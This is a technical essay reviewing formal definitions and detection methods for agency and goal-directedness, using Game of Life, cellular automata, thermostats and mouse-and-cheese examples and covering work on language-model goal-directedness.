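Krakovna and Kumar defined robustness exactly for the Game of Life. A pattern p is robust for a property P within a set C of surroundings if placing p in any of those surroundings leads to a board with property P. For example, an eater is robust for the property "only the eater is left" within the set of surroundings that contain only gliders heading towards it. Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to the ball in the valley. They compare the glider to the satellite, because it doesn't return to its old course if a collision redirects it.

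The definition also has some odd consequences. In Life, an isolated on-cell or pair of on-cells dies at the next step. A board containing only well-separated single cells and pairs therefore goes blank, and it goes blank again if we add another stray cell. The system has a large basin, a single target and recovery from disturbance, so the blank board seems to be optimising for emptiness. Krakovna and Kumar at first accepted this, but they changed their minds when they realised that the same reasoning makes every finite pattern an optimising system. A block, for example, "recovers" just as well from stray cells that die elsewhere on the board.

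One way to distinguish these cases is to run the same board without the pattern. The stray cells die whether or not the block is there, but the gliders would keep moving if the eater were absent. This comparison shows what the pattern contributes, which the definition of robustness leaves out.

However, it would not determine which goal to attribute. The eater is robust for the property "only the eater is left", but also for "no gliders are left" and "fewer than a hundred cells are on". Krakovna and Kumar suggest looking for the smallest such property, but do not say how to measure its size. *Defining optimization* raises an extreme version of the problem, in which someone takes any run and claims that its exact outcome was the target. Requiring a broad basin rules this out for a single run, but anything with a simple attractor still qualifies.

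### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett treats attributing goals to a system as a strategy for predicting its behaviour. From what he calls the physical stance, we predict the behaviour from the laws that govern the system's parts. From the design stance, we predict it from how the system is supposed to work. From the intentional stance, we assume that the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. We can predict what the robot in the valley will do much more easily by supposing that it wants the ball at the bottom and has noticed the wall than by following the currents in its circuits.

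On Dennett's view, we should take the intentional stance towards a system if doing so improves our predictions. This criterion is awkward in the Game of Life, where the rule already predicts everything perfectly and attributing a goal could only reduce the computation needed. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a different test. They assume we know the physical dynamics completely, and ask whether we can assign beliefs and goals to the physical states without contradiction.

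### Physical states as beliefs

The belief part of this test comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which starts with a machine that receives an input s in state m and moves, possibly at random, to a state m′. An interpretation of the machine involves a hidden variable h, such as which of two coins somebody is tossing. It consists of a model φ(s|h), which gives the probability of each input for each value of h, and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns each physical state m a probability distribution ψ(h|m). We read this distribution as the machine's beliefs about h in state m.

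The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine can go from m to m′ on receiving s,

ψ(h|m) φ(s|h) = P(s|m) ψ(h|m′) for every h,

where P(s|m) = Σ ψ(h|m) φ(s|h), summed over h, is the probability of the input according to the interpretation. This is Bayes' theorem with physical states written into it. The left side is the prior belief times the probability of the evidence given h. The right side is the overall probability of the evidence times the posterior belief, which has to be the belief we assigned to the machine's next state.

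For example, Virgo and colleagues consider a counter that adds one for each +1 it receives and subtracts one for each −1. Let +1 stand for heads and −1 for tails. Suppose the coin is one of two kinds, which land heads 75 per cent or 25 per cent of the time. If the counter shows k, let its belief that the coin favours heads be

ψ(favours heads|k) = 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ).

The probability we assign to the coin favouring heads is 1/2 when the counter shows zero, 3/4 at one and 9/10 at two. If the counter shows one and the next toss is heads, Bayes' theorem gives (3/4 × 3/4)/(3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4) = 9/10, the belief we assigned to two. If the toss is tails, it gives 1/2, the belief we assigned to zero. The assigned beliefs agree with Bayes' theorem at every other number too, so we can describe the counter as a perfect Bayesian reasoner about the coin.

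The counter also has other consistent interpretations. If the coins land heads 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, we replace 3 with 9 in the formula, and a count of two then means about 99 per cent confidence instead of 90. Nothing in the counter favours either interpretation. Both would still be consistent if it were counting people in and out of a shop, because the condition depends only on the machine and not on its surroundings. The free energy principle derives the model from the statistics of the actual environment. Virgo and colleagues deliberately do not, because they want to allow for a reasoner whose beliefs are consistent but wrong.

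Every machine also has a trivial interpretation. If h has only one possible value, that value always has probability 1, and both sides of the condition equal φ(s|h).

Non-trivial interpretations are harder to find, and noise can eliminate them. Suppose that any state can follow any other, whatever the input. The condition then requires every possible next state to carry the same posterior belief, so the interpretation assigns the same belief to every state. This is true however unlikely the jumps are. A counter with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any other number would lose all its non-trivial interpretations, although in practice it would still track the coin almost as well. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, which real organisms would surely need.

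The condition is too lenient when an interpretation gives an input a probability of zero, because both sides of the condition are then zero and the machine may respond to that input in any way. We can interpret a glider using a more general version of the condition, which lets the hidden variable change from step to step. Suppose the hidden variable is a clock that alternates between tick and tock, and in the model the surrounding cells are always off. We interpret the wedge as certainty that the clock is at tick, and the rocket as certainty that it is at tock. On an empty board, the glider alternates in time with the clock, so the interpretation is consistent. If debris destroys the glider, the interpretation is still consistent, because it gave the debris a probability of zero.

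### Adding goals

Biehl and Virgo extend the idea to goals by using a standard kind of decision problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP has the same loop as reinforcement learning, except that the agent receives only partial information about the environment's state, called the hidden state. A solution is a policy π\* that gives, for every possible belief about the hidden state, the action with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less.

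Now give the machine an output ω(m), which depends on its state. Biehl and Virgo say we can interpret the machine as solving the problem if its beliefs are consistent, with its outputs now playing the part of the actions, and if in every state

ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)).

The machine always does what would be best if it held the beliefs that the interpretation assigns to it. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the pair of machine and problem, so on their definition a physical system isn't an agent by itself.

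The counter, for example, can be interpreted as having either of two opposite goals. Suppose it opens an awning over a terrace when it shows a number above zero and closes the awning otherwise. In both interpretations, the hidden variable is whether the climate is wet or dry. In the first, +1 has a probability of 3/4 in a wet climate and 1/4 in a dry one, and the reward is for keeping out rain and letting in sun. In the second, those probabilities are swapped, and the reward is for keeping out sun and letting in rain, as somebody growing ferns might want. The counter's behavior is optimal under both interpretations, even though they give it opposite beliefs and opposite goals. We therefore can't work out its goal from its behavior without already knowing its beliefs, or its beliefs without already knowing its goal.

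The definition also assumes that the machine, its inputs and its outputs have already been identified. It can therefore be applied to an entity only after that entity has been identified using one of the earlier criteria.

### Goals from behaviour alone

We often don't know a system's internal states. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, therefore use only its outward behaviour, meaning the probabilities of its next output after every possible history of inputs and outputs. These probabilities contain more information than a recording of one run, because they include how the system would respond to inputs it never received.

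To attribute beliefs and a goal to a system, an observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's outputs and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't see. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment. The goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other behaviour would make success more likely, the observer may describe the system as believing it is in that environment and trying to succeed there.

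Combining belief and goal in one object affects how beliefs change. Suppose the first step has a 0.9 probability of leading to success and situation X, and otherwise leads to no success and situation Y. The system can't tell X from Y. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring the first. A second success is worth nothing, so the best choice is always B. From then on, the system behaves as if it were certain of being in Y, although Y had a probability of only 0.1. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' theorem if we also assume at each step that success has not yet happened.

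Every system has at least one such interpretation, because any behaviour is optimal in an environment where success is certain. Requiring the system's behaviour to be the only optimal one rules out this trivial interpretation, but McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system still meets the requirement for some environment. A rock that never moves is one example. Its environment could give it a 50% chance of success at each step until it moves, and no chance after that. A rock that stays still for ever then succeeds with probability 1, whereas one that moves after n steps has a (1/2)ⁿ chance of never succeeding. Staying still is the only optimal behaviour, so we can say that the rock believes it must not move and wants to succeed.

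Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours. Its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. Requiring behaviour to be uniquely optimal therefore separates deterministic systems from random ones, but does not identify which are agents. In the mathematical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo doubt that asking whether behaviour is optimal for some task can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

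McGregor and colleagues see a possible solution in the limits of real systems. Suppose a driver must take the second exit from a road but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always turning off means taking the wrong exit, and never turning off means missing both. Turning off with probability q succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is highest, at 1/4, when q is 1/2. Among drivers without memory, random behaviour is uniquely optimal after all. So the goals we can attribute to a system depend on what else it could have done, and a realistic account of its limits might rule out the sillier ones. McGregor and colleagues have only begun to work on this, and they accept that their theory can't yet distinguish better attributions from worse ones among those it permits. That distinction was the central point of Dennett's proposal.

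### Agency relative to a frame

If one system has many interpretations, agency might depend on the observer as well as the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that it always does. They start from the requirements of Barandiaran and colleagues: a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, and a goal or norm. They list adapting to circumstances to pursue the goal separately, as a fourth. They argue that we can't decide whether a system meets any of these requirements without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

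Where a system ends and its surroundings begin can depend on how we draw the boundary. In Niels Bohr's example, a person holds a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model of it. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

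Adaptivity is a good test of the argument because it looks like something we could simply measure. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees adapts if any change of output in response to input counts as adapting. But if adapting means changing the rule that connects input to output, the thermostat doesn't adapt, because it does the same thing every time the room is at 18 degrees.

This example alone could merely show that "adaptive" has two meanings, each with a definite answer. But suppose the thermostat also lowers its threshold when people keep turning the heating down. If we count the threshold as part of the rule, the rule has changed and the thermostat has adapted in the second sense. We could instead count the threshold as part of the thermostat's state, like a number in its memory. Then one fixed rule takes the temperature and the stored number and gives an output, and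 the thermostat hasn't adapted in that sense. Both descriptions are accurate and predict the same behaviour. So for this property, the argument holds even after we agree on what "adaptive" means.

### Agency as a feature of the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject this conclusion. If agency depended on the observer's frame, they argue, it would be a property of a perspective and could no longer be an objective feature of a system. They also think that behaviour is a poor guide. The best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, and two systems may behave alike for very different internal reasons. They therefore look at how a system processes information, and divide systems into three classes. I is the input, R the response and T the transformation from one to the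 other:

| Class | How it responds | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + noise | The strength α, but not because of the input |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + noise | An internal state that remembers past inputs, while T keeps its form |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + noise, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | The transformation itself, depending on past responses |

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that every Class III system is one.

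Three simulated devices illustrate the classes. The first is a thermostatic switch that responds at once and keeps no trace of earlier inputs. The second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. Under a repeating signal, its plot of current against voltage settled into a loop that it kept retracing, which is a sign of memory. The third is a memristor with extra variables that slowly adjust its sensitivity according to its recent activity, and its loop kept shifting. In another test, as the signal's frequency gradually rose, the sensitivity of the adaptive device increased, while that of the ordinary memristor settled to a constant value.

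These measurements show a real difference between the devices, but the classes don't avoid the choice that caused trouble for the thermostat. Let xₜ stand for all the numbers that specify Tₜ. We can then rewrite Class III as

Rₜ = F(xₜ, Iₜ) + noise, with xₜ₊₁ = G(xₜ, Rₜ),

where F and G never change. This is a system with memory and a fixed rule, which is how Kagan and colleagues describe Class II. They use the same reasoning themselves to keep the ordinary memristor in Class II. Its resistance changes, but the equations that govern the resistance don't. The equations that govern the adaptive device's sensitivity don't change either. The sensitivity does change more slowly than the resistance, but a boundary based on speed would need a reason for putting it at one speed and not another.

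Their treatment of thermostats has a similar problem. They list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is an engineer's term for switching fully on or off. Class I also requires that we can recover the input from the output, apart from noise, but when a thermostat is on, we can infer only that the room is below the threshold. The simulated switch isn't much like a household thermostat, since it changes between its two settings on a fixed timetable, whatever the input.

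### Relative but not arbitrary

Speed is also relative to a frame. A ball rolling along the floor of a train has one speed for a passenger and another for somebody on the platform, but neither can choose what that speed is, and physics has a rule for converting one into the other. Both agree on whether the ball hits the wall of the carriage. So Kagan and colleagues are wrong to infer that whatever depends on a frame is merely a matter of perspective. But Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame or a rule for converting between frames, and they describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary.

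A definition of that kind could help settle the dispute. If some measure of agency gave the same result in every reasonable frame, agency would be a feature of the system in the sense Kagan and colleagues want. Their own hierarchy would have to put a system in the same class however we divided its variables into state and rule, which it currently doesn't. If every proposed measure gave different results for two equally accurate descriptions of the same system, Abel and colleagues would be right. They argue for this one property at a time and leave a general proof for later.

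Even without a proof, an observer can't attribute any goal or belief they like. Once we have chosen a target and a set of disturbances, a system either returns to the target or it doesn't. Once we have chosen a model of the coin, we can't describe the counter as becoming less confident that the coin favours heads after it records heads. We can also compare frames by how well they predict, which Abel and colleagues suggest as a possible way to choose between them. If we infer from some disturbances that the robot's goal is to have the ball at the bottom of the valley, we can predict how it will respond to a wall it hasn't encountered before. The goal we attributed to the rock predicts only the behaviour we used to construct that goal, and attributing to the glider a belief that the board is empty doesn't help us predict what happens when it meets debris.

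Both interpretations of the awning's goal predict exactly the same movements, so prediction could not show which is right. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that wider context could, for example if a device's designer intended one interpretation or evolution selected for it. If somebody had wired the counter to a rain gauge to keep a terrace dry, we would have good reason to prefer the first interpretation. An entity that nobody designed has no such intention behind it, so the evidence would have to come from its history of selection, if it has one.

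## Can agents be detected from trajectories alone?

An entity's history of selection is rarely recorded. Researchers more often have recordings of a system's behavior, and want to know whether these are enough to find the agents in it.

The answer depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose something that looks like a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, turns right and reaches a piece of cheese. It might be looking for cheese, or it might be a clockwork toy that always turns right. There are four grades of evidence we could have about it:

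| Evidence | What we would learn about the mouse |
|---|---|
| One run | It turned right when the cheese was on the right |
| Many runs from varied starts | Which way it turned in each arrangement that happened to occur |
| The rule of the system | Which way it would turn in any arrangement, if we can do the calculation |
| Freedom to intervene | Which way it turns when we move the cheese ourselves |

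### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to detect agents from a single run. They take the system's inputs and outputs as given and compare two ways of predicting the outputs. A device description gives the probability of the next output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description gives the system a utility function, which scores outcomes, and predicts that the system will usually take the action that is best by that score. It leaves a probability ε for other actions, since agents make mistakes.

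Let D(y|x) be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, give to the outputs y when the inputs are x. Let A(y|x) be the same for the agent descriptions. Orseau and colleagues give each group a prior probability of 1/2, so by Bayes' theorem

P(agent | x, y) = A(y|x) / [A(y|x) + D(y|x)].

The result also depends on how much weight each description gets within its group. In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write as a program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter descriptions get more weight. A falling stone is then a device, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path. A neural network that plays go is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal of winning takes only a few words to state, while describing it as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe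 either way.

These weights put a fixed ceiling on the odds in favour of an agent, however long the run. A general programming language can express a program that works out the best action for some goal and takes it, and this program counts as a device. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device whose weight is lower by only a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising devices for computing time. But agents' planning would not be penalised, so almost anything might then look like an agent, and they suggest lowering the agents' weights to compensate. They accept that the probability is subjective, and two observers who set these penalties differently can disagree about the same run.

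Their experiments use much smaller sets of descriptions. An experimenter steers a triangle around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is described as a device, it reacts only to its own last move and to which of six kinds of cell is in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. If it is described as an agent, it knows the whole map and wants one of the four balloons.

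To see how the scoring works, suppose the triangle circles round a block of four empty cells for 24 steps. It meets four situations, six times each, and always makes the same move in a given situation. A device model that starts with no preference among the moves gives those six moves a probability of

1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84.

For all four situations together, the probability is about 1 in 50 million, compared with 1 in 2.8 × 10¹⁴ if the 24 moves were guessed at random. Heading for a balloon doesn't explain the circling, because the triangle keeps moving away from each one. If the triangle had instead taken 24 steps straight to a balloon, with only one best move at each step, the agent model would have given this path a probability of 1 in 100.

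The results for five of the paths are below. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under the descriptions, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
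| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Almost 1 |
| Made for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Almost 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

These results match what most people would say, but they depend heavily on which descriptions are available. The path with two targets is classified as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. Otherwise, its score as an agent would be 92.14 (lower is better), and the device description would fit better. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, but the list of goals did not include avoiding walls. Neither kind of description fits the random path well. Pure guessing would have scored 138.6, better than both, but the formula has no third category, so it gives a 92 per cent probability that the path came from a device.

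In every case, the experimenter chose the triangle's moves, so the triangle did no planning. The method therefore shows which description better predicts a path, but doesn't determine what produced the path.

### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores systems instead of sorting them into two categories. It defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the system's decisions by assuming it optimises that function.

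This requires a prediction for agents of every level of competence, not only perfect ones. For each level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume as little else as possible. For a mouse that makes a single choice d in a situation s, these behaviours have the form

P_β(d|s) = exp(β × E[U|d,s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U|d′,s]),

where E[U|d,s] is the expected utility of the choice and the sum covers all the options d′. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β predicts the mouse best, and subtracts what we would get by guessing among the n options:

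score = max over β of the average of [log₂ P_β(d|s) − log₂(1/n)].

Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. If the utility is +1 with cheese and −1 without, the best β is about 0.69. The score is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural logarithms that MacDermott and colleagues use. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores one bit. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero, as does any mouse whose choices can't affect whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, regardless of whether it is good or bad for the mouse.

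MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a small grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, the score for the true goal also fell, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have only those squares as its goal.

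The same problem arises with means and ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a mouse can only get cheese by reaching a certain square, it must score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. So we can't tell from the score which of these the mouse wants for its own sake. The score also depends on where the recorded runs went. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if, for example, they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different parts of the grid.

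Both methods need someone to specify which variables are the actions. If the range of allowed goals is broad enough, that choice can determine the result. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Both methods also need more than a trajectory. Orseau and colleagues must know the map to work out which moves bring a balloon closer. MacDermott and colleagues can estimate a system's behaviour from recorded runs, but they must be able to try other behaviours in the same environment to find out what a goal would predict.

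### Ability, willingness and internal maps

Later work has mostly applied these ideas to language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures confuse a lack of goal-directedness with a lack of ability. They define goal-directedness as

(R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀),

where R is the system's average performance on a task, R₀ is the performance of random actions and R\* is what the system would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. If random actions score 10, full use of the system's abilities would score 18 and the system scores 16, its goal-directedness is 0.75. A weak system that does its best scores 1.

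To estimate R\*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy height measurements that it could repeat without limit. They first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. Most of the eight models they tested, all available by early 2025, did worse than their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements. Those models are long out of date, but the method shows that separating ability from effort requires separate tests of ability, not just recordings of the tower task.

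Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the system in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, to navigate mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, which is good evidence that it was responding to the task rather than to an accident of the layout.

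Arghal and colleagues then put a key in a maze that had no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. From these runs alone, an observer might conclude that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, or that the key merely distracted it. The researchers also trained separate classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity and used them to recover a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that looks like a mistake in the real maze could be sensible given the model's own map.

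Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. They also ask whether a mouse that goes to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

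The black hole shows only that some environments provide no evidence about a goal. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about their score, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness. We could learn more by putting the mouse somewhere else. The question about the cheese is harder. Swapping the piece of cheese or feeding the mouse first would rule out some answers, but other goals will always fit the mouse's moves in every situation we have tried. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculations become intractable once several agents respond to one another, as they would in most of the worlds where we might look for undesigned agents.

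### Two rules that produce the same run

Doubrovinski proves that, for a single run, better statistics can't remove some of these difficulties. The November 2026 proof is about individuals and uses a very simple pair of cellular automata.

Two different rules can produce the same run. Suppose each cell in a row holds two bits, one in an upper layer and one in a lower layer. The frozen rule changes nothing. The shifting rule keeps the upper layer fixed and moves everything in the lower layer one cell to the right at each step. If the upper layer starts with the pattern 1,0,1 in cells 0 to 2 and again in cells 10 to 12, and all other bits in both layers are zero, the shifting rule moves only zeros. Both rules then produce the same still picture with two copies of the pattern.

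We can distinguish the two rules by intervening. Suppose we write 1,1,0 in the lower layer beneath the first copy. Under the frozen rule, these bits stay there and the second copy is unaffected. Under the shifting rule, they move along the row, and after ten steps all three can be read beneath the second copy and are no longer beneath the first. With a pattern of q cells, about q bits reach the second copy, however far apart the copies are.

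The two copies are isolated from each other under one rule but not under the other. Because the recordings are identical under both rules, any method that uses only the recording, including any measure of information, must give the same result for both and be wrong about at least one.

The example works for a common reason, even though its important layer is empty. A run shows what a rule does only in the situations that occur during the run. In the Game of Life, a cell and its eight neighbours can be in 512 different arrangements. A glider crossing an empty board has four shapes, and by Beer's count each has 22 cells that are live or have a live neighbour. The journey therefore shows at most 89 of the 512 arrangements, including the blank one. It doesn't show what the rule does in the other 423, which include most of those that could arise if the glider met debris.

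A single run can also be enough. If a board of 100 × 100 cells starts at random, all 512 arrangements of a cell and its eight neighbours will almost certainly appear at the first step. Somebody who already knows that each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours, and that the same rule applies everywhere, can then work out the complete rule from that one step. A random start in both layers would have revealed the shifting rule just as quickly. Doubrovinski's result therefore means that one run isn't always enough.

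### It matters how much gets through

Doubrovinski proves that even a record of which later regions change when we alter each region isn't enough to settle everything.

In this example, each cell holds, say, eight bits. Under the copying rule, each cell's contents move one cell to the right at each step. The compressing rule also moves them one cell to the right, but keeps only their parity. The first bit becomes 1 if an odd number of the eight bits were 1 and 0 otherwise, and the other seven become 0.

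Suppose every cell starts either blank or with only its first bit on. The summary of either kind of cell is identical to the cell itself, so both rules produce the same run, in which a pattern moves to the right. The two rules also match in which interventions make a difference. If we alter a cell's contents freely, then under either rule some alterations will change the cell one place to the right at the next step, and none will change any other cell.

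But suppose the pattern is four cells long, and we write 32 bits we choose into it. The copying rule carries all 32 forward with the pattern. The compressing rule keeps only one bit per cell, so four bits survive the first step and the other 28 are permanently lost. On Doubrovinski's definition, the moving pattern is a persisting individual only under the copying rule, because an individual has to carry its alterations forward. To distinguish the two systems, we have to both intervene and measure how much of the information we wrote survives.

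### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

The same problem arises for agents. The clockwork mouse turns right, and so does a mouse that has learned where the cheese is, so we can't tell them apart from a recording in which the cheese is always on the right. Kenton and colleagues propose a test that can distinguish them, based on their definition of agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

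Their mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips a quarter of the time and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, and give it enough trials to find out. Going right now gives a chance of only 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also switch if we leave the ice alone and usually put the cheese on the left. The clockwork mouse will keep going right in both cases.

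Kenton and colleagues distinguish this kind of intervention from changing the value of a variable. Pushing the mouse to the left changes its position once, whereas changing how slippery the ice is alters the mechanism that connects the mouse's choices to its position. The mouse has to be able to learn about this change before we look for a response. If the ice was always equally slippery, ordinary recordings contain no evidence of how the mouse would respond to a change.

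The test can also separate means from ends, which MacDermott and colleagues' score could not. Suppose we make the cheese appear at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cares about its position only because of the cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice. If it still responds, it cares about its position for some other reason. Kenton and colleagues turn these comparisons into an algorithm that changes one mechanism at a time and holds the others fixed. It labels some variables as decisions and others as the goals those decisions serve. They prove that it gives the correct answer under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that we can make all the changes we need.

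This approach avoids a weakness that Kenton and colleagues find in Orseau and colleagues' method, which looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves like something that wants to stop the water, so that method could mistake it for an agent. Kenton and colleagues' approach would not, because the rock would not grow if somebody widened the pipe. They also point out that a system with a single yes-or-no action is so easy to describe that attributing a goal to it cannot shorten the description, whereas even a simple system may adapt.

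A thermostat fails the test because, if we rewire the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, a program trained by reinforcement learning usually fails once its training is over, but the training process passes. The result therefore depends on how much of a system's past we include. For example, a bacterium may be unable to adapt to a change within its lifetime, while its population would adapt by evolving. The population could then pass the test even though the bacterium fails.

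The test can also miscount agents. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a model of a person and a robot who share the same goal, it attributed all their decisions to one agent. The researchers hope to correct this in later work. For now, finding that decisions serve a goal doesn't establish how many individuals make them.

### When other runs can replace an intervention

Interventions are often impossible. Nobody can rerun the history of life with different continents, for example. But in Conway's Game of Life, flipping a cell partway through a run has the same result as starting from the altered board, so anyone who already has a recording of the run from that board doesn't need to intervene.

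The same is true of Kenton and colleagues' changes to the ice. In a world with one fixed rule, slippery ice and rough ice are different arrangements of cells, so replacing one with the other doesn't require changing the rule. A large enough collection of runs would include mice on both kinds of ice. It could even include Garden of Eden configurations, since these can occur at the start of a run.

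Some proposed measures of goal-directedness already apply to collections of trajectories. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of patterns in Lenia, discusses Heylighen's suggestion that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin of attraction. Runs from many starting states can show how far the basin extends, whereas one run shows only a single path into it. The study leaves open whether the shape of the basin is enough for a general measure of goal-directedness.

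However, runs can replace an intervention only if they match in everything except what we are testing. To find out what a glider contributes to the future of a board, we need two runs whose starting states differ only in the glider's 22 cells. On a board of 10 × 10 cells, the other 78 must match, and two randomly filled boards will agree on all of them about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts. In practice, someone has to choose the starting states deliberately or know the rule and calculate the missing runs. Anyone who knows the rule of a deterministic cellular automaton can simulate every possible intervention, so the two strongest grades of evidence differ only in the computing they require. If the rule is random, we also need to run each starting state many times.

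The recordings must also be complete. If we recorded Ann's and Ben's notes but not the coin, we couldn't tell from any number of recordings whether Ben was copying from Ann. We could find out by altering Ann's note before Ben wrote his. Varied runs can therefore replace interventions when we record the whole state of the system, but not when something unrecorded affects several of the things we recorded. Kenton and colleagues leave discovering agents without experiments to future work.

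Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models, and even less likely to hold for something that arose by accident. The proof also assumes that the agent and its actions are already known.

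Interventions don't determine which variables we should use. If we leave the cheese out of the model of the mouse on the ice, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm will label the mouse's position as its goal. If we leave out the mouse's choice, the algorithm may label the position as a decision. Kenton and colleagues describe the choice of variables as a frame, much as Abel and colleagues do. A common design in reinforcement learning has one part that acts and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The algorithm finds two agents with different goals when the model includes all the variables, but only one in a coarser model of the same program.

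Doubrovinski's method has a similar limit. It considers every possible region of cells, so nobody has to choose a region in advance, but it takes the cells as given. If we replaced each complete configuration with a single code number and recorded only the sequence of numbers, the sequence could contain all the information in the original run. But it would have no parts to alter separately, and we could not tell whether it described one copy of a pattern or two.

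## How can an individual be followed through copying, splitting and merging?

Two blocks at opposite ends of a Life board have identical content, so no measure of that content can show which of them a later block came from. One way of tracing family trees in simulations has the same limitation. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), every cell of the grid is a small neural network that spreads mutated clones of itself, and the researchers colour each cell with a code calculated from its complete genome. The colours show where a genome has spread, but two cells with the same genome get the same colour, whichever parent they came from.

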